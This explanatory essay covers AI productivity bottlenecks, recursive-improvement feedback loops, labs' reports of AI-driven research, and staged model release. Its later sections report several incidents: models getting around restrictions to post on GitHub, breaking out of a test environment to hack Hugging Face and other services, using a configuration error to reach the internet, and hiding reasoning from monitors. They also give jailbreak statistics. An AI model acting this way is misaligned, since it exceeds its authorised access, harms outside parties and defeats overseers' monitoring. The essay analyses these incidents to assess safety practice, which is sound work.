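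Reviewers in open-source projects do not seem to be slower with agents' work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects accepted agents' pull requests faster, on average, than people's, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. One possible reason it gives is that agents' pull requests may be smaller and more focused. The difference in speed would then mostly reflect which jobs people give to agents, not how long a reviewer needs for the same job done by an agent and by a person.

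Review time can also be a misleading measure because it falls when a firm stops reviewing code. At the company with the target, the slowest tenth of pull requests took about 66 hours or more at the worst point in 2025. This fell in early 2026, but mostly because more code bypassed human reviewers. Among pull requests that still received written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours, compared with 63 before the rise. Skipping review removes the bottleneck, but people then lose a chance to catch mistakes.

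### The productivity J-curve

A firm can widen a bottleneck without giving up review, but this takes time and money. *Complementary investment* is the spending on training, data, software and reorganisation that a technology needs before it yields a return. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that such investment makes measured productivity fall at first and rise later, in a J-shaped curve. It falls at first because the firm spends working hours training employees and creating new procedures, but official statistics mostly do not count the results as output.

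The contract team can show how this works over two years:

- **Year one.** The senior lawyers spend 8 of their 40 review hours a week teaching junior lawyers to review ordinary contracts. This leaves 32 hours for review, so the team finishes 16 contracts a week instead of 20. With the same 200 hours of paid work, measured productivity falls by 20 per cent.
- **Year two.** The senior lawyers return to review full time, and the juniors add 16 hours a week. With 56 review hours, the team finishes 28 contracts a week, and measured productivity is 40 per cent above where it started.

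Both measurements are misleading because they leave out training. In year one the team also trained reviewers. If we value that training at the 4 contracts a week the team gave up for it, productivity did not fall. In year two, some of the 8 extra contracts come from that training, but anyone who ignores it will credit all 8 to better technology or harder work. The tool still matters, because without it the juniors would have no spare time. Preparing 28 contracts by hand would take 224 hours a week, more than the whole team has.

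The economic historian Paul David studied the electrification of factories, a precedent that Narayanan and Kapoor also use. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s. At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor, which drove the same shafts and belts. The gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around a shaft, and build lighter, single-story factories.

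Some evidence suggests that AI follows a J-curve as well. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used US Census Bureau data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021 and found that industrial AI reduced productivity and profits at first, before longer-term gains. The early losses fell mostly on older businesses. The study covers AI in factories before ChatGPT, and those firms also had to buy robots and hold more unfinished goods. An office that buys a drafting tool has less to change, so its losses may be smaller and shorter.

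Executives also expect the gains to come later. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 per cent of executives had seen no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. The whole group expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, and American executives expected 2.25 per cent. Both figures are much smaller than the gains on single tasks. Across all four countries, executives expected output to rise by 0.8 per cent and employment to fall by 0.7 per cent, so nearly half of the expected productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. These gains are only forecasts, and sales per employee can miss real benefits, such as better work at the same price.

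### Telling a delayed gain from an absent one

A poor result today is equally consistent with a delayed gain and with a technology that will never produce one. David's factories are a precedent only because electricity eventually raised their productivity. Anyone who uses the J-curve to explain disappointing figures should therefore be able to identify the investment and say roughly when it will raise output.

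Investment is the easiest part of the J-curve explanation to check. If a firm is training reviewers, rewriting procedures and changing who approves what, its output may be low now and rise later. If it has bought the tool and changed nothing else, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in many traditional companies, there is little reason to expect a later rise. Researchers could compare firms that bought the same tool at the same time but differed in whether they reorganised. If the explanation is right, delayed gains should appear mainly in the firms that reorganised.

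Time since adoption also matters, because gains in output may be delayed. At the company with the target, pull requests took ten months to double, and Demirer and colleagues found that the effect on releases built up over some 30 weeks. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, when many firms had been using agents for a year or less, so their result could be too early. If output at the firms in these studies is still flat after three or four years with agents, while they keep producing more code, delay will be a much less convincing explanation.

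Better models complicate this test because they may raise output in 2027 regardless of earlier investment. In their study, He and colleagues could not separate the effect of practice from that of new models. When they treated August 2025, a month without a release, as if a model had come out then, they found as large an effect as for the real releases. Demirer and colleagues think that better models matter more than practice. Among the first people to use Claude Code, the effect on commits shrank, levelled off for several months, and rose sharply only when a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, arrived. The gain did not grow among the 2022 users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same.

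A fairer comparison would be between new adopters of AI and firms that adopted it two years earlier, with both using the same model in the same month. If the earlier adopters finish more work per hour of labour, the extra output comes from what they have built up. If new adopters do just as well, the earlier years of adjustment added little, and most of the gain came with the model.

AI may also remove the bottleneck by taking over the slow step. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that the GitHub study's researchers expect this as the technology improves. For the contract team, a tool that safely cut senior review from 2 hours to 1 would double output to 40 contracts a week. The other staff could keep up, since 40 contracts at 3.6 hours each would take 144 of their 160 hours. Until review gets faster, halving drafting time again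 would not increase output.

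## How AI tools and their revenue speed up AI research

The use of today's AI tools can speed up AI progress through two feedback loops, one in research and one in revenue. If a coding agent helps an AI developer's researchers find a better training method, the next model improves, and the researchers then have a better agent. Customers also pay for the tools, and the developer can spend that money on chips, data and staff to build better models.

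A developer can run the research loop without customers, by using a new model in its own laboratory months before releasing it. The revenue loop requires people who will pay, or at least investors who expect them to.

### When progress sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how strong these loops would have to be to produce *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. The paper uses this narrower idea because "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) can mean anything from AI that contributes to its own improvement to AI that builds its successor alone.

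Let *A* be the efficiency of a developer's algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same capability with half the computing power, *A* has doubled. If the amount researchers add to *A* each year also doubles, *A* keeps growing at the same percentage rate. For that rate to rise, the yearly addition has to more than double. In terms of elasticities, a 1 per cent increase in *A* has to raise the yearly addition by more than 1 per cent.

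*A* affects the yearly improvement in two ways. There is a direct effect, because past discoveries can make new ones easier to find, or harder if researchers have already made the easy ones. There is also the loop: better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help researchers improve the algorithms. A gain has to pass through both links of the loop, so the loop's strength is the product of their elasticities. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

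direct effect + (response of improvement to capability × response of capability to algorithms) > 1.

Take two invented cases with a direct effect of 0.3, in which a 1 per cent gain in algorithms raises capability by 0.8 per cent. If a 1 per cent gain in capability raises the yearly improvement by 0.5 per cent, the total is

0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7,

and the acceleration fades. If it raises the yearly improvement by 1 per cent, the total is

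0.3 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 1.1,

and progress accelerates. The table gives the years each case takes if *A* starts out growing at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year, with a total of exactly 1 for comparison.

| Algorithms become | Total 0.7 | Total 1.0 | Total 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as efficient | 1.5 years | 1.4 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 times as efficient | 6.6 years | 4.6 years | 4.1 years |
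| 1,000 times as efficient | 46 years | 14 years | 10 years |

Even in the fading case, the algorithms never stop improving. The two cases reach the first doubling only about two months apart, so it would be hard to tell them apart from a year or two of data, although they differ by decades later on.

### What weakens the loop

The table assumes that the elasticities stay constant, but a shortage of chips, for example, can lower them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. If a better model proposes twice as many experiments but the company doesn't have the chips to run the extra ones, much of the model's help is wasted. If this cuts the response of improvement to capability from 1.0 to 0.5, the accelerating case becomes the fading one.

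AI tools may speed up research less if researchers still have to decide which results to believe. A better algorithm also adds less to the finished model when data or computing power for training is scarce.

There are signs that computing power is already scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2 per cent. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity, so OpenAI's researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for the chips.

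A loop can also pass the threshold for a while and then drop below it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training has two necessary parts, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts total computing to 55 per cent of its original level. Making it infinitely efficient would cut the total to 50 per cent, so the tenfold improvement already achieves nearly all the possible gain.

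One METR experiment suggests that agents run out of easy gains. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding gains at roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish *narrow* capability, which helps improve algorithms, from *broad* capability, which produces value in the rest of the economy. The research loop needs only the narrow kind. Models could improve rapidly at tasks where a program can check the answer, such as making training code run faster, without improving as quickly at negotiating a supplier contract. But a narrow system might discover a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

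### A threshold of 15 per cent

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, AI tools and experimental computing into a single quantity, research effort. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places the results of many benchmarks on one scale. After some rearrangement, the condition becomes

return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1.

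The *return to research* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, which makes the return 1. It estimates the last term from how past models' scores rose with training compute, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The estimate is 6.5, so a one-point gain on the index requires algorithms that are roughly 15 per cent better (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

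The middle term, how much each point of capability raises research productivity, is the hard one to measure, but we can work out how large it has to be for the loop to sustain itself. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. If gaining another point takes 15 per cent better algorithms, that point has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

The paper roughly estimates the actual figure at 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear speed-up at that time, and that it later made them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9 per cent a point, compounded. A rate of 15 per cent a point would have required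 productivity to rise about tenfold.

The 9 per cent figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gain. Speeding up people's tasks also speeds up research as a whole by less, since research also needs chips. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4 per cent a point. The calculation also takes its two numbers from different models, since the staff who reported a fourfold gain were describing Claude Mythos Preview.

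The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper cites one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, the return to research would then be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the paper assumes, the return is lower and the threshold higher.

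An average over 16 points could also hide a larger effect from the later points. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but may become so in the near future. I think it is more likely than not that the loop is still too weak, mainly because the fourfold gain is doubtful, but the numbers are too imprecise to rule out the opposite.

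### What the laboratories report

AI developers have started to publish figures on AI's role in their own research. Some measure how much of the work AI does and others measure how fast the work goes, and the two are easy to confuse.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged (accepted into its own software) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

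Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled what the eightfold rise implies when other work is a bottleneck. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code still requires the same planning and checking, Jones's weak-link limit means they could at most double their code output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that much of the new code is different in kind, such as quick tests of ideas that nobody would have bothered to test before. Kwa presents the model as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

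Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though the company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had found that an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence because of its small size, its wording and how hard it is for people to make such estimates accurately.

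Tests with a fixed goal give clearer results. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Speeding up this code is a narrow capability in the paper's sense, because a program can time the code and check that it still works.

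In a more open-ended test, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the performance gap each method closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, with computing that cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

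Anthropic also tested whether models can choose what to work on. It took 129 moments at which a researcher had followed a bad lead and had models suggest what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. The figure for its predecessor from November 2025, Opus 4.5, was 51 per cent. Anthropic selected moments when the researcher went wrong, so the 64 per cent doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The increase is more informative, because every model was tested on the same moments.

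Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that starts at AL0, where AI has no part in the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels:

- **AL3:** AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4 ("leads"):** AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
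- **AL5:** AI works with no human involved.

Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but Anthropic found none at AL5.

These figures are shares of Anthropic's current work, which includes jobs that nobody would have done without AI. In April, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Such jobs raise Claude's share of the work but do not necessarily speed up the development of the next model. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that developers have no standard way to measure such shares and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

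OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. But an hour of an agent's time is not worth an hour of a researcher's. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person than ever before, though they also had more chips to use.

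### An outside look at Anthropic

These figures don't measure how much faster the models themselves are improving. The best evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation in which METR saw internal data and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the assessment's central result, that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on the company's own version of the Epoch index (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

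METR also estimates that overall progress is about twice as fast as before, but it thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this share is also very uncertain. On these figures, progress without the additional help from AI would have been roughly 1.2 times as fast as before.

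Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi traces them from at least 1.5 times in the September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 times in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in pace. A single jump would raise the year's average without making later progress faster.

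There are other reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate broader progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make the work harder to verify but argues that the redacted details could help others go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much.

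Even if the twofold figure were solid, it would not mean that the acceleration sustains itself, because that requires progress to speed up while inputs such as computing and staff stay fixed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but training compute was still growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that leading laboratories' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Nobody has observed how the pace of progress changes when both stop growing.

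The staff polls in METR's report are more suggestive. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A gain of 15 per cent per point compounds to a doubling over five points, so the latest gains would pass the threshold if the answers were accurate and the internal model were fewer than five points ahead of Mythos 5. But METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, since staff answered informal questions on Slack with little thought, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

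METR also found no significant obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in this finding. Based on a simple extrapolation, thezvi thinks complete automation of AI research could be less than a year away. That would require the feedback loop to stay as strong as it is now or get stronger, and Anthropic redacted the evidence on possible bottlenecks.

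### From revenue to computing power

The calculations so far leave out the money that tools earn. A more capable model brings in more revenue, which buys computing power and data to train a still more capable one. Revenue also buys chips for experiments and for running AI agents, which speeds up work on algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues show that these loops add to the research loop, so together they can pass the threshold even when none does alone.

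In the fading case, the direct effect is 0.3 and the research loop is 0.4. Dividing the loop by 1 − 0.3 to allow for the direct effect gives 0.57, which is again below 1. If a 1 per cent gain in capability also raises the developer's budget by 0.5 per cent, and the computing and data bought with a 1 per cent larger budget raise capability by 0.8 per cent, this second loop adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If 1 per cent more computing for research raises the yearly improvement in algorithms by 0.2 per cent, the remaining loop adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2/0.7, or about 0.11. The total is then 1.08, so progress accelerates, though more slowly than if the research loop were strong enough alone, because building a data centre takes much longer than installing better software, which a developer can do in a day.

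How the budget responds to capability is hard to measure, partly because revenue reports mix different quantities. *Booked revenue* is what a company has earned from customers in a past period. A *run rate* is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. A hypothetical company that sells $1 billion of AI services in January, with monthly sales growing at a rate of eightfold a year, would sell $6.7 billion in December. Its run rate would then be $81 billion, but its booked revenue for the year would be only $37 billion. The run rate will become money for chips only if customers keep paying.

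According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Total revenue can accelerate like this without any company growing faster, so the trend isn't clear evidence that the feedback loop between AI revenue and research is strengthening. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises. For example, if one company with 90 per cent of sales grows 3.5-fold every year and another with 10 per cent grows tenfold, their combined sales grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it accounts for most of the total.

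Most of the money that laboratories spend comes from investors, not customers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how a gain in capability changes a developer's whole budget, including what it can raise. Spending on frontier models is thus less closely tied to the use of everyday tools than it first appears. Investors may pay for a larger training run because they expect future sales, long before offices have found a use for the current model. They may also become more cautious while sales are still rising, which would shrink the budget.

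Money also can't always buy computing power quickly. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.

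## Releasing AI in stages and what each stage reveals

A developer earns money from a new model only once customers can use it, but releasing it to all of them at once exposes them all to its faults. *Staged release* means widening access to a system in steps and deciding at each step whether to continue. This gives the developer a chance to find faults while few people depend on the system. The chance of finding them depends on how much the system is used at each step and how closely that use resembles later use.

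### From GPT-2 to "iterative deployment"

OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, is the best-known early example. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse, so it released the model in stages over about nine months. The smallest version came out in February and a version with 355 million parameters in May, followed by versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that it felt confident enough to continue partly because it had found "minimal evidence of misuse so far". It had also seen beneficial uses and learned from outside partners.

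That evidence was weak, because people who misuse a model rarely announce it, and we can learn little about a larger, more fluent model from a lack of interest in a small, clumsy one. OpenAI also couldn't undo any of the steps, because anyone who had downloaded a version could keep it. Staging could only delay the full release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

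Many developers now keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use the model over the internet, so they can withdraw the model later. They lose this option if the weights leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

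OpenAI's current argument for stages puts more emphasis on learning. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company argues that no fixed set of tests can reveal in advance everything a model will do, so developers should also deploy the model on a limited basis, watch it closely, and turn whatever goes wrong into better tests before they widen access. OpenAI calls this "iterative deployment".

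### Five stages

A cautious release of a highly capable model can have five stages, though developers may merge some of them or run them in parallel.

| Stage | Question to settle before it starts | Evidence available by then |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | May staff give the model real work and access to company systems? | Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour |
| Outside testers | Is the model ready for experts to attack? | Records of how it behaved for staff |
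| Selected customers | Do the safeguards hold well enough for real work? | Testers' findings, and checks that the repairs worked |
| General access | Is it safe with people whom the developer has not vetted? | Incidents and complaints from the first customers |
| Wider permissions | May it do more without approval, or take on more sensitive work? | Its record with narrower permissions |

The vendor of the contract team's drafting tool, for instance, might release a new version first to its own lawyers, then to a few invited specialists, then to 20 companies and then to everyone. Wider permissions might let the tool send its amendments to a supplier before a lawyer has read them. A clean record at drafting is only partial evidence that the tool is ready for that step, because a lawyer was there to catch the bad drafts.

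### What a clean trial can rule out

Suppose the 20 companies use the new version for 10,000 sessions without a serious incident. The true rate of incidents may still be above zero. If each session goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* sessions all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean trial, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent:

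(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

If a trial of *n* = 10,000 sessions produces no incidents, the 95 per cent upper bound on the incident rate is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. For any long trial without incidents, the bound is close to 3/*n*. If the tool then goes into general use at a million sessions a day, this bound allows for up to 300 incidents daily. The vendor would need 3 million clean sessions to lower that to one a day. Whether 300 a day is acceptable depends on the incident. A misnumbered clause does little damage, whereas an email that tells a supplier the highest price the company would pay could be very expensive.

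The bound holds only if somebody notices every incident. If the vendor's monitoring catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. The sessions must also be independent. If 100 testers each run 100 nearly identical sessions, the trial provides closer to 100 observations than 10,000, and the bound rises to about 3 per cent.

The mix of users also changes as access widens. Suppose the tool makes a serious mistake on 1 in 100 old leases and never on anything else, and that old leases are 1 per cent of the trial. The trial then contains about 100 of them and has a 37 per cent chance of passing without an incident. If old leases make up 20 per cent of the work after general release, a million sessions a day will produce about 2,000 incidents, nearly seven times the upper bound. The trial can also miss rare situations. One that comes up once in 100,000 sessions has less than a 10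 per cent chance of appearing in the trial, but will come up about ten times a day after general release.

Attackers weaken the inference further because they search for a request that works, then repeat it and share it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get a model past its restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a high refusal rate can still be poor protection against someone who keeps trying. An attacker with ten independent tries, each with an 8.5 per cent chance of success, would have about a three in five chance of succeeding at least once. This is not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals.

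Developers can gather more evidence before releasing a model by simulating the release. They run the new model on material from past use, with simulated tools in place of live ones. AI Brief (2026) reports that OpenAI's version of this method was off by a median factor of 1.5. If it predicted 10 incidents per 100,000 conversations, the real number would fall between about 7 and 15 half the time. The method is useful, but the material comes from people who were using an older model, and they may use a better one for different work.

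### Internal use of a long-running model

OpenAI's clearest example of a stage that worked was internal. In the spring of 2026, it had a general-purpose model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

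In one case, the model found a better training method while working on a public contest to train NanoGPT in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to report only to the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules called for posting results on GitHub. The model got past the restrictions on outside access and posted its method there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The damage was slight, but OpenAI could not take the method back, even with the model still at the narrowest stage of release.

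OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It found that the model was worse at remembering its instructions in long sessions, and trained it to remember them better. It also gave users a clearer view of the model's actions and added a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would approve. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. It restored limited access and by 20 July had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks.

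There is good evidence that internal use exposed the faults, but weaker evidence that OpenAI has repaired them, because the company tested its safeguards on the same kinds of failure it had designed them to catch. OpenAI also made its own judgement that the actions the safeguards missed were "low severity". One was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, and it did no harm only because it timed out.

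### Harm before release: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI also had a far more serious incident. While it was testing its models' hacking ability, they broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected the environment to contain them. OpenAI's monitoring had focused on internal deployments and frontier training runs and did not cover every job in which a model used tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

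OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, its customers were using the models with stronger safeguards than its own testers were. That makes sense if harm comes mainly from what users do with a model, but not if the model can attack other companies by itself. In that case, the risk begins as soon as the model can run programs, long before anyone decides to release it, and staging customer access does nothing to prevent harm at that point.

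OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, and held back a large training run until 28 August while it tightened isolation and extended its monitoring. In September, an agent in training still used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, for 11 days. It then had AI agents attack its research environments. They found weaknesses in almost all the services there that still had outside connections, for purposes such as logging. But ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that no route to the internet was trivial to exploit without its monitors noticing.

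OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and now keeps its most capable models off the internet during training. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, also found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems. Since July, OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. An estimate based only on the incidents OpenAI knew about in July might therefore have been much too low.

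### The rollout of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks with no human involved, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given a general goal. The rules then require safeguards during development as well as before release, and call for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified those safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

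On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had, and it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. The release then went through the stages quickly:

- **Internal use:** OpenAI required the model to pass an alignment test, which checks whether it stays within what people have authorised, before staff could use it. OpenAI gave its staff the model weeks before launch.
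- **Outside testers:** OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests and safeguards, covers evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.
- **Selected customers:** On 3 September OpenAI opened the model to a limited set of organisations. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that this was to let businesses fix weaknesses in their systems first.
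- **General access:** Paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).
- **Wider permissions:** OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity uses for a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems. On 29 September OpenAI added "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, to the system card.

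OpenAI based part of its case on a test it built from the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very difficult hacking exercises and left bait that would let them attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, took the bait in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, although even 100 tests in which a model never took the bait would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per cent.

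OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious unwanted behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but had also become harder to monitor. Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. If monitors caught 80 per cent of one model's bad actions and 40 per cent of another's, the second model would receive half as many flags without behaving any better. Weaker monitoring probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Astra also did better in tests that examined its actions, such as the one with bait. But OpenAI can't assume that bad behaviour also fell by half.

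The shortest stage, a few days with selected customers, is the hardest to defend. It can expose a common fault and may give some firms time to fix their worst weaknesses, but it will not reveal slower effects. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says that substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also meets the Critical threshold, to ChatGPT subscribers and developers. It costs developers $1 per million input tokens, and OpenAI suggests using it to enter invoices into accounting software. To prevent misuse, OpenAI now relies on the protections it built for Astra, which Terra shares, instead of limiting access to a small group of users.

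Anthropic had earlier restricted the release of Claude Mythos. The model's capabilities still led to regulatory scrutiny, and on 3 September the Pentagon affirmed its ban on the model. OpenAI argues against both unrestricted release and confining such capabilities to a few organisations, because attackers can already do real harm with weaker models, while many defenders have old and badly maintained systems. Under a restricted release, a hospital that was not among the selected customers would get no help finding its flaws. Wider access would help the hospital but would also give attackers more chances to get past the safeguards, and a few months of experience are too little to tell which effect is larger.

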